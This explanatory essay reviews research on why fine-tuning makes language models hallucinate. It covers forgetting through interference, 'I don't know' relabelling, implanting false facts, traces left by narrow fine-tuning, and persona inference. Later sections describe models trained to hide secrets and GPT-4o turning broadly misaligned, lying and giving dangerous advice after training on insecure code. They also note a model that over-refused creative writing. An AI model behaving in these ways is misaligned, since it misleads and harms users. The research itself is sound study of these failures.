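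Gekhman and colleagues favoured the first explanation, because the harm spread to kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at answering questions about who founded a company. The effect was smaller on these new kinds of question, where the coefficient on unknown facts was −3.0, compared with −8.3 for the kinds that appeared in training. Similarity between the old and new facts therefore seemed to matter too.

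Training on maybe-known facts gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training only on highly known facts, the ones the model was surest of. This was because the model became better at retrieving facts it only partly knew.

The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the model trained on the original answers responded to every test question and, at its peak accuracy, got 43% right and 57% wrong. The model trained on the relabelled answers declined 41% of the questions, got 36% right and got 22% wrong. Further training did not reduce its accuracy on the questions it answered. Per hundred questions, relabelling led to about 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer correct ones.

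### Guessing from the wrong examples

These models' accuracy on unknown questions was near zero throughout, so their overall score could fall only if they began to miss questions they had once been able to answer. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how a model responds to questions it could never answer.

They began with the best strategy for a model that has to reduce its training loss on questions it knows nothing about. It can't match each answer to its question, but it can learn how common each answer is across all the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and write it as the single distribution P that minimises

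Σ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, L is the loss and sᵢ is the training signal for example i. In cloning, the signal is the demonstrated answer, and the best P simply gives each answer its frequency. This is how the parcel chatbot came to name Leeds, Bristol and Hull in fixed proportions. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on the same guess when it met unfamiliar questions after training.

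To check this, they fine-tuned two copies of the language model Llama 2 7B on different sets of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, the familiar questions had evenly spread answers, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B half the time and C the other half. Both models gave high probability to the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards 25% for each letter and the second towards 50% for B and 50% for C. The difference can only have come from the unfamiliar examples, because they kept everything else the same.

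An experiment with trivia questions comes closer to Schulman's worry. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers relabelled the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model instead gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" responses to random training questions, the model abstained at about the same rate whether or not it knew the answer. A labeller who doesn't know what the model knows is in much the same position as someone assigning those responses at random.

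RL followed the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so. A reward model also gave high scores to unfamiliar claims in general, true or false, when the unfamiliar examples in its training data all had high scores.

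This matters for long answers, where checking every fact during RL is too slow and expensive. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on text that Llama 2 had written. Unfamiliar claims in that text are usually false, so they have low scores. RL with this cautious reward model produced biographies and plot summaries with fewer false statements than cloning did, and at least as many true ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the cloned model described a small, yellow, furry dog living with a boy called Jimmy, while the RL model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

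These experiments support Schulman's account of what a model learns from an answer it had no way of knowing. But Kang and colleagues trained every model on at least some unfamiliar questions, so they could not measure how much of the guessing came from the unfamiliar answers.

### Habit, lack of room or interference?

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) re-examined facts that a model knows before fine-tuning and loses afterwards. They count an answer as a hallucination only if it is wrong and the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. They trained their main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts.

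Within two passes, the model had learned the question format and answered 93% of the test questions correctly. As it then memorised the unknown facts, its accuracy fell to 78%. When the researchers left those facts out, accuracy remained at about 96%. The small model's accuracy fell more on facts it had only half known, from 64% to 43%. Two larger models, with seven and eight billion weights, ended 11 to 12 points less accurate than versions trained only on known facts.

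Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The first, from Schulman, is that the model learns to answer whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. The second is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts displace old ones. The third is interference, in which a new fact distorts the stored facts that most resemble it.

To separate them, the researchers taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training method were identical, and the model learned all the invented facts in both cases. After a million invented facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the name-like places and by no more than 4 with the identifiers. Changing the answers from real countries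 to invented countries or identifiers made almost no difference.

Limited capacity does not easily explain the result, since a million facts require about the same capacity whatever the places are called. The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 places with each kind of name.

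| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has a vector k called its key, and each possible answer, such as Italy, has a vector u. The memory is a matrix W that links the keys to their answers, and the score of answer y for subject x is

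s(y, x) = u_y · W k_x

The model gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose that it now trains on a new subject j with answer a. To a first approximation, one training step changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

η · [u_y · (u_a − ū)] · [k_j · k_h]

Here η is the step size and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The last bracket is the overlap between the two keys. Because the keys are similar, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. One step changes little, but thousands add up, and the model's answer for Milan changes to Greece once Greece's score passes Italy's. Facts whose correct answer has only a narrow lead should be forgotten first, which fits the heavier loss among half-known facts.

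The theory is only a rough guide. It predicts that forgetting increases with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. If the similarities in the table are the overlaps, this product is at least 200,000 for a million identifiers and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should have caused more forgetting, but they caused less. Kaplan and colleagues describe their theory as qualitative, and it does put the four kinds of name in the right order when there are equally many new facts of each kind.

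They argue less convincingly against a habit of guessing as the cause than against a lack of room. They assume that such a habit would do similar damage whatever the new places were called. Schulman's argument doesn't require this, and networks usually generalise most to inputs that resemble their training examples. A habit of guessing could therefore produce the same gradient if a model that learned to guess about places with names like Bergadena also guessed about Milan, while one that learned to guess about "Loc_fcfb46ee" guessed only about identifiers.

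Measurements inside the model favour interference between similar facts over a habit of guessing. Interference should change how the model represents a real place such as Milan, while a habit of guessing need not. During the first pass, the representations of real places shifted by about 5%, whether the new places had identifiers or name-like names. The shift then stayed there if the new places had identifiers, but grew to about 11% if they had name-like names.

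### Freezing weights and self-distillation

If the damage comes from absorbing new facts, a developer can prevent it by making those facts hard to absorb. These models contain attention layers, which pass information between words, and feed-forward layers, which earlier research links to the storage of facts. Kaplan and colleagues froze one type and trained the other. When they trained only the attention layers, the small model learned the question format but almost none of the unknown facts, and it kept nearly all of its old ones. To get the same protection on the two larger models, they had to train only a single component of the attention layers.

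Some developers want a model to learn new facts, and for them Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known facts, save a frozen copy as a teacher, and continue training on the full set with the loss

L = L_task + λ · KL(teacher ‖ student)

L_task is the usual cloning loss, the student is the model still in training, and λ sets the strength of the second term. That term, the KL divergence from before, grows as the student's probabilities move away from the teacher's.

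| Training of the small model | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to about 2 and barely reduced new learning. Penalties on changes to the weights did much worse, leaving accuracy between 80% and 83%. In a separate test with invented places, the researchers applied the self-distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, and it worked about as well as the full version. Applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. The probable tokens include the competing answers, so holding their probabilities steady keeps Greece from becoming more probable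 than Italy.

The problem is much milder on ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Its accuracy on known facts rose from 82% to 87%, then fell to just under 80% by the fifth pass, so stopping after the third pass would have avoided the loss. With self-distillation it finished at 85%, and the quality of its responses did not suffer. The test had only 229 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little.

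The study's definition of hallucination excludes wrong answers to questions whose answers the model never knew. In the attention-only run, the model learned to reproduce only 1% of the demonstrated answers to the 8,000 unknown questions. Since the demonstrations included no abstentions, the model presumably gave false answers to most of the rest, and none of those errors counts as a hallucination.

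### Demonstrations the model could have written

Becker and colleagues changed the demonstrations instead of the training method, an approach they call Recall Rewrite. They started with 3,468 crowd-written examples and had a stronger model break each response into claims and write five questions about every factual one. The base model, Qwen3 with four billion weights, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if the base model gave a supporting answer to at least two of the questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. The stronger model then rewrote the response without the unknown claims, or turned it into a refusal if too little was left. About 79% of the factual claims survived.

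Becker and colleagues compared it with two earlier methods. FLAME replaces human responses to factual prompts with the base model's own, and UNIT removes claims that the base model assigns a low probability. Each fine-tuned model then wrote biographies of 500 people, which automatic fact-checkers compared with Wikipedia. The last column below is calculated from their reported percentages.

| Demonstrations | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
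|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones. Its score on the main measure of factuality rose from 34 to 76, but this overstates the improvement because the measure counts every refusal as a perfect answer. The refusals were mostly about people for whom the ordinary cloned model made things up. But the model also became too cautious elsewhere. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

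UNIT gives less dramatic but cleaner evidence for Schulman's claim. Its model refused no more often than the ordinary model and made as many supported claims, but about a third fewer unsupported ones. FLAME's failure also shows that training a model on its own writing can reinforce the claims it made up.

In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known facts across three training sets built from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. When all the factual claims in the answers were known, the model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When half were known, it refused 13, and when none were, it refused 4. The share of claims supported by Wikipedia fell from 52% to 39% between the first two sets and then hardly changed. Only the first set's answers contained nothing that the model would have had to guess. The sets also differed in the number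 of claims per response, and the researchers tested only one base model.

Besides better demonstrations, later stages of training can reduce hallucination. Becker and colleagues also tested published versions of OLMo 3, an open-weight model, from successive training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, 31% of the claims in its biographies were supported. The figure rose to 46% after preference training and to 52% after RL, while refusals rose from 9 to 229.

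### Losing an answer and inventing one

Schulman considered a model asked for the title of a film it has never read about. Kaplan and colleagues studied models that knew which country Milan was in but later got it wrong. These two errors can have different causes and remedies.

| Study | Where it looks for errors | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues (closed-domain tasks) | Tasks whose material is in the prompt | Neither claim |
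| Gekhman and colleagues | Mixed questions, though only known ones can lower the score | Loss of known facts; the "I don't know" experiment also tests invention |
| Kang and colleagues | Questions at every level of familiarity | Invention where knowledge is missing |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Questions the model had answered correctly | Loss of known facts |
| Becker and colleagues | Biographies and other descriptions, where both errors can occur | Mainly invention, without separating it from loss |

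Kaplan and colleagues have therefore not refuted Schulman, although they list behaviour cloning among the explanations that their evidence counts against. They make a good case that interference causes much of the forgetting that Gekhman and colleagues attributed to a habit. But their remedy, self-distillation, does not solve Schulman's problem, because the teacher has itself trained on questions that all receive answers. Keeping the student close to the teacher preserves old facts but does not train the student to answer "I don't know" when asked about *Solo*.

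The evidence mostly supports Schulman on the questions he had in mind. Kang and colleagues found that a model handles unfamiliar questions the way its demonstrations handled them, and Becker and colleagues found that a model invents less when its demonstrations stay within what it knows. But neither result means that cloning has to teach bluffing, since both teams changed the behaviour by editing the demonstrations. Unfamiliar facts are also only part of the cause, because a model trained only on familiar questions, all of them answered, has still never seen an example of declining to answer.

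To measure that part, an experimenter could train several copies of a base model on the same examples of abstaining, vary only whether the other answers were familiar to it, and ask questions that the base model could never answer. Becker and colleagues came closest to this with their three training sets. They also asked standard and Recall Rewrite models about concepts that don't exist, so any confident answer was made up. The standard model, trained on the original demonstrations, declined 44% of these questions, and the Recall Rewrite model declined 66%. The rewritten data contained more refusals as well as fewer unknown facts, so either change could explain the difference.

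## What does the training objective specify when every weight can change?

Schulman's argument assumes a fixed knowledge graph, but as readers of Goldberg's essay objected, ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights that store facts. A model that trains on the question about Han Solo might therefore just learn the title. One reader compared this to pre-training, which they thought doesn't teach a model to lie. Another pointed out that the training makes "Solo" a more likely answer the next time someone asks, which is what a developer wants. The same reader doubted that tuning only the last few layers would leave the stored facts unchanged.

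Fine-tuning can add facts. The small model in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments learned about 95% of the unknown facts it trained on. But pre-training is a poor example of training that avoids false statements, given what Kalai and colleagues proved about base models. Learning the title of *Solo* also doesn't better prepare a model for a question about another film it has never read about. Whether it guesses or says it doesn't know depends on what else it learned from the demonstration.

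### Three ways to lower one loss

The loss on this demonstration is −log p, where p is the probability that the model answers "Solo". The weights affect the loss only through p, so any two models that give "Solo" the same probability have the same loss, however they arrive at it. A toy model makes the alternatives explicit:

p = k + (1 − k) · a · g

Here k is the probability that the model retrieves the title, a is the probability that it names a film when it retrieves nothing, and g is the probability that such a guess is "Solo". If k = 0, a = 0.2 and g = 0.1 before training, then p = 0.02 and the loss is 3.91. Training can lower the loss by storing the fact, since raising k to about 0.08 brings p to about 0.1 and the loss to about 2.30. Training can also make the model answer whether or not it knows the title, and raising a to 1 gives the same p and loss.

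The remaining possibility is that the model learns something about the speaker. The demonstration puts the title in the assistant's reply, and a model can infer a character from the examples it copies, so it may come to expect the assistant to know films and state their titles. In that case, *a* rises for the assistant but not for, say, a forgetful film-goer in a short story.

New prompts would tell the three changes apart:

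| What changed | Han Solo question in other words | Question about a film that doesn't exist | Han Solo question put to the forgetful film-goer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stored the fact | "Solo" | No change | "Solo" becomes available, if the character remembers |
| The model answers whether or not it knows | A plausible guess | An invented title | A plausible guess |
| The model expects the assistant to know | A plausible guess | An invented title | No change |

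Training can produce any mixture of these, and the loss formula doesn't determine the proportions. They depend on what the model has already learned, the format of the data, which weights change and how many examples share a pattern.

Suppose the toy model is trained on a thousand demonstrations like this one, each about a different film. Each film has its own k, but they all share a. If training adjusted k and a directly, a single demonstration would at first push its own k about ten times as hard as it pushed a. But all thousand demonstrations push a, so the total push on a would be about a hundred times the push on any one k. The habit of answering, which the demonstrations share, should therefore form first. That habit alone can't bring the loss below 2.30, so the model must then store the titles one at a time unless its guesses improve. Kaplan and colleagues' model likewise learned the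 format of the questions before it learned most of the unknown facts.

### The push on each token

What the model already knows enters through the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes. For every token i, the model computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

If y is the token in the demonstration, the loss is

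−log p_y = −z_y + log Σ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the loss is p_y − 1 with respect to z_y, the demonstrated token's logit, and pᵢ with respect to the logit of any other token i. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability.

If the model already gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.9, the upward push on its logit z_y is 0.1. If the probability is 0.001, the push is 0.999, about ten times as strong. The push also lasts longer when the starting probability is lower. With the other logits held fixed, z_y must rise by 4.4 to take the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, but by 9.1 to take it from 0.001 to 0.9. Cloning therefore pushes hardest on the demonstrated tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. When a demonstration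 answers a factual question, these tokens tend to state facts the model hasn't learned.

Developers can choose a different loss. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, replaced −log p with other functions f(p) that fall as p rises. The upward push on the demonstrated token is then

−f′(p) · p · (1 − p)

For −log p, this gives 1 − p, as before. For the simpler loss −p, it gives p(1 − p), which is close to zero for unlikely tokens.

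| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push with −log p | Push with −p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Which loss worked better depended on how well the model could already predict the demonstrations. In mathematics, where models gave the training tokens an average probability of about 0.8 before fine-tuning, the usual loss raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 20% to 23%, and −p raised it to 37%. Applying the usual loss only to tokens with a probability of at least 0.2 raised it to 38%. In medical reasoning, where the average probability was about 0.5, neither loss was consistently better. On puzzles with large letters drawn in keyboard characters, where the average probability was about 0.01, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35% after training with the usual loss and none after training with −p.

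A loss that gives little weight to unlikely tokens might discourage the model from guessing, but it would also make an unlikely token such as "Solo" hard to learn. Li and colleagues measured task accuracy, not hallucination, so their results don't show which effect would be larger. As a compromise, *InfoSFT* (2026) gives most weight to tokens of middling probability. On mathematics, code and reasoning, models trained this way learned more for a given amount of forgetting.

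### Ignorance and disagreement

A model can give a demonstrated token a low probability either because it is uncertain or because it strongly favours a different token. For example, it may favour "ball" where the demonstrator wrote "truncated icosahedron". In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the second case a "confident conflict". They identify it by the low entropy of the model's predictions, which concentrate on a few tokens. In a pilot experiment, ignoring tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy almost eliminated the damage that fine-tuning did to the model's general abilities.

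Their full method keeps all the tokens but multiplies each one's loss by a measure of the entropy, so that conflicts contribute little to training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 19,000 mathematical solutions written by a larger model. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score on general tests by 4.6 points, while the weighted version lowered it by 1.0. The two versions produced almost identical results in mathematics. For another model, GLM4-9B, weighting reduced the drop less, from 6.0 points to 3.9.

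Diao and colleagues explain the damage by saying that conflicts produce very large gradients and uncertainty produces smaller ones. The formula for the logits only partly supports this. A demonstrated token with a probability of 0.001 receives an upward push of 0.999 in both cases. When the model is uncertain, the downward push is spread thinly over many tokens, but in a conflict almost all of it falls on the token the model had given the highest probability, which may well be something it had learned correctly.

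Another approach keeps the loss unchanged and rewrites the demonstrations. *MixSD* (2026) argues that fine-tuning damages a model because people and other systems write text to which the model assigns low probability, even when the fact it states is simple. In its method, the base model writes the training text. Each token comes from the model either with or without the correct answer in its prompt, chosen at random. The resulting text usually contains the new fact but stays close to the model's own wording.

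Ordinary fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B all of a set of invented facts but cut its average score on five general tests from 72% to 46%. With an even mixture of the two sources, it learned 97% of the facts and its average remained at 72%. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, saw its average fall from 57% to 40% with the mixed text and to 14% with the original answers.

That small model also shows that a model can reach a low training loss while getting worse at something it could do before. After ordinary fine-tuning, it could recite 99% of the facts from memory, but it had lost much of its ability to read them from a prompt. When the researchers put the relevant facts in the prompt among fifty others, it answered only 9% of the questions, although it had answered all of them before fine-tuning.

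### Facts that spread

Learning one unlikely sentence can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. For *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts. They then trained a model on each text separately, mixed with ordinary training data. One text stated that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also described human skin, sand and polluted water as vermilion.

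The researchers call this "priming" and measure it as the average increase in the key word's probability across other prompts on the same theme. They could predict it from the probability the model gave the key word in the original text before training on it. There was often a lot of priming when that probability was below about 0.001, but very little when it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three presentations of a text were enough to produce it.

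This agrees with the idea that unlikely tokens do the most damage, but the gradient on the logit doesn't account for the threshold. It starts at 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and at 0.999 for one with a probability of 0.001, so the two barely differ. The total distance the logit has to move is a more plausible explanation. Sun and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing how quickly the models memorised a text with how quickly priming grew. The two rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers say they still don't know the mechanism.

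They had more success in reducing the effect. One method adds versions of the text that lead up to the surprising word through intermediate ideas, which makes the word less surprising. This cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other models. Another method computes the usual changes to the weights, then discards the largest 8%. PaLM 2 still memorised the text, but priming fell by a median of 96%.

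So two sets of weights can reproduce the sentence about joy almost equally well, even though only one of them leads the model to call polluted water vermilion. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention weights, and likewise showed that what a model learns from the same examples depends on which weights are trained.

### Documents and chats

The format of the training text can affect whether a model treats a statement as a fact about the world or as something the assistant tends to say. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They wanted a model to learn the contents of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. They first used machine-written documents about the constitution, in several styles. To turn these into a matching set of chats, they had Claude write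 a question for each document and used the document, lightly rephrased, as the answer. They then trained separate models on the documents and the chats.

In every style tested, the document-trained model did better on tests of factual recall and hallucination about the constitution. It had only a slight advantage on open-ended questions about the model's values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this is because models get most of their information from documents, while chats mainly teach them how to use it. A model trained on chats might therefore learn that the statements in them are true, or it might learn that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about this subject.

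This is close to Schulman's worry, except that the habit belongs to a character. The experiment doesn't establish it, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents work better. If training on chats simply taught the constitution less thoroughly, the chat-trained model would have more gaps to fill and would probably do worse on both factual tests. To separate the explanations, one could take a chat-trained model and a document-trained model that recall the constitution equally well, and ask both about provisions the constitution doesn't contain. A habit of fabrication would make the chat-trained model invent more details about them.

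Other evidence suggests that the difference depends less on conversation than on which words count in the loss. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false facts through both documents and chats. Chats were less effective when only the assistant's words counted, as is usual, but worked as well as documents when the user's words counted too. Perhaps a model is less likely to treat a claim as a peculiarity of the assistant if it also has to predict users who take the claim for granted. But these tests measured whether the models accepted the false facts, so fabrication on the same subject could still depend on the format.

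### How firmly a model holds a trained fact

Slocum and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model that repeats an implanted fact also behaves as if it were true. They defined belief by three measurable properties: the model uses the fact in other tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the same way as things it learned in pre-training. For each false fact, they usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents and as many ordinary web pages.

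One set of training documents described a world in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers then asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. For most of the implanted facts, the model's answers to such questions fitted the false version. Telling the model that its training had included something false, and that it should use common sense, made only a small difference. Its answers also usually stayed consistent with the false fact through a four-turn debate with another model. Putting a false fact in the prompt changed the model's answers too, but the effect often collapsed under this kind of pressure.

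Less plausible falsehoods took hold less firmly. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance applied this law in physics problems, yet identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, was trained to recognise implanted falsehoods. It caught most of them but missed many of the most plausible, such as invented recent events. On most of the tests, the probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training predicted fairly well how well the implanting worked.

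The variety of the documents affected how widely models used the false fact. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and compared paraphrases of a single description with documents written from up to 20,000 different prompts. Models trained on either set gave the false answer when asked directly, but those trained on varied documents were much more likely to use the false fact in other tasks and in estimates. Writing a paraphrase requires only the fact's usual wording, while a recipe, a news story and an engineering manual each connect the fact to something different.

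Training a model on a false fact can disturb its other beliefs. In the blog post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a probe scored statements from 0 to 1 for how true the model appeared to consider them. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average scores for obviously true and obviously false statements were initially 0.88 apart. Training on one of three false facts reduced the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78, while training on either of two sets of ordinary dialogues left it unchanged. The post attributes the reduction to the facts being false, but training on mathematical problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so an abrupt change of subject may explain part of it.

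Related beliefs sometimes changed as well. After training on bad baking instructions, a 3-billion-weight model's scores for statements implied by those instructions rose by 0.27. The larger model's scores for such statements did not rise, even though it treated the instructions themselves as correct. Each group contained only twenty statements, so the comparison is rough.

### Traces on unrelated text

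A pattern shared by all the training examples can affect the model even when it processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that they or others had trained for narrow purposes. Some had learned a false fact, and others had been trained to give risky advice, hide a secret word or show a preference for cats.

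The researchers ran random web text through each fine-tuned model and through the same model before its narrow training. They recorded the activations, the numbers passing through the middle of each network, for the first five tokens of each text. They then averaged the difference between the two models' activations over 10,000 texts, which gave a direction in which the fine-tuning had shifted the model. They added a multiple of this average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on the false baking documents began to write about a method for making cakes.

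To measure how much the differences revealed, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases with five questions to the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39% of cases, even with fifty questions.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by predicting text about cakes even before the context mentions them. To test this, they replaced each fine-tuned model's activations along the shifted direction with the original model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. It also lowered the loss on ordinary web text in two of them, so the shift had been making those two worse at predicting such text.

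Mixing other material into the fine-tuning data removes most of the shift, because a shift toward cakes no longer helps on every example. Even one web page for every ten fine-tuning documents noticeably weakened the traces, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably name the topic. However, some models, especially a small Llama, then learned the false fact less well. Slocum and colleagues also added web pages to their training data, because their models otherwise mentioned the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

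These results don't carry over directly to the training of a general assistant. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace in models that had gone through broad chat training. Such data covers so many subjects that few topics recur in every example. But a way of responding can still recur. If every question in the data receives an answer, varying the subjects doesn't remove that pattern.

### What the objective settles

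For a given set of demonstrations, the objective determines how often the model should ideally give each answer to each training prompt. Together with the model's current probabilities, it also determines how strongly each token pushes on the logits. The effect on stored facts, habits or the assistant's character depends on the network's existing weights and the rest of the training data. Training on the same example could produce either Schulman's bluffing model or the readers' model that simply learns the title.

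Developers often check a fine-tuned model by measuring its loss on demonstrations that they held back from training. If the held-back questions all have answers, as the training questions did, this check can't show whether the model guesses when it doesn't know. A model that guesses will still have a lower loss than one that says "I don't know". Developers could test for guessing by asking about a film that doesn't exist.

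## Does a model infer a character from the examples it copies?

A demonstration that answers "Solo" might teach a model that the assistant is a character who knows about films. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic describe fine-tuning this way in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), and credit the idea to earlier writers. In their account, a model learns to reproduce a vast range of characters during pre-training, because predicting a novel or a forum argument means predicting what the people in it will say. Fine-tuning then narrows down which of these characters the assistant is, because each demonstration favours the characters who would be likely to respond that way.

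### Demonstrations as evidence

Let P(c) be the probability, before training on a demonstration, that the assistant is character c. Let P(y | x, c) be the probability that this character would give response y to prompt x. Under the persona selection model, the demonstration is evidence about the assistant, so Bayes' rule gives each character's new probability:

P(c | x, y) = P(c) · P(y | x, c) / Σ P(c′) · P(y | x, c′)

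The sum runs over all the characters. It has the same form as the sum for the parcel chatbot, with a hidden character in place of a hidden location.

Suppose there are only two candidates. A careful programmer has a prior probability of 0.95 and writes insecure code 1% of the time. A careless or malicious programmer has a prior probability of 0.05 and writes it half the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability of the bad programmer is

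0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.025 / 0.0345 ≈ 0.72

After two examples of sabotaged code, the model assigns a probability of about 0.99 to the author being someone who sabotages code, because each example multiplies the odds by 50. If such people also tend to give harmful advice in the pre-training text, the model will give more harmful advice too, even though no demonstration contained any.

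Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a security class, so the careful programmer would write it too. If both characters comply 90% of the time, the example favours neither, and the probability of the bad programmer stays at 0.05 however many examples follow. But this depends on the two rates being very close. If the careful programmer complied only 80% of the time, 25 examples would make the two characters equally likely.

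Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but in a simple case it pushes in the same direction. Imagine that the model stores one adjustable score per character and converts the scores into the probabilities P(c), just as it converts logits into probabilities for tokens. One step of training on the demonstration then pushes the score of character c by an amount proportional to

P(c | x, y) − P(c)

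For the bad programmer, this is 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67 without the instruction and zero with it. Real networks have no such list of scores, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only reweights what a model already predicts. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero. For example, no character in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so fine-tuning has to build that ability some other way. Marks and colleagues describe this as the model learning that the assistant knows the format.

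### Small sets of good examples

Schulman described two cases in 2024 that fit this account. In one, about thirty examples taught ChatGPT its limits. He said that early versions had been trying "to play the assistant", and an assistant who admits to having no email account probably can't call a taxi either. He also told Patel that a model fine-tuned only on English conversations behaves well in Spanish, although it sometimes replies in the wrong language. He said this was because the model "latches onto the right, helpful persona". Fine-tuning on text alone similarly produced reasonable behaviour with images.

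But neither case requires the model to have inferred a character. If a network represents an English question and its Spanish translation in much the same way, whatever it learns about answering one will apply to the other. The thirty examples may have taught a general rule about actions outside the chat window. Better evidence for a character would come from behaviours that have little in common except that the same sort of person does both.

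### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws and the assistant didn't mention them (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. In the standard test for it, the model answers eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another model grades the answers.

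They also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither set produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, as one would expect from the two-programmer example. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect of insecure code was strongest in GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

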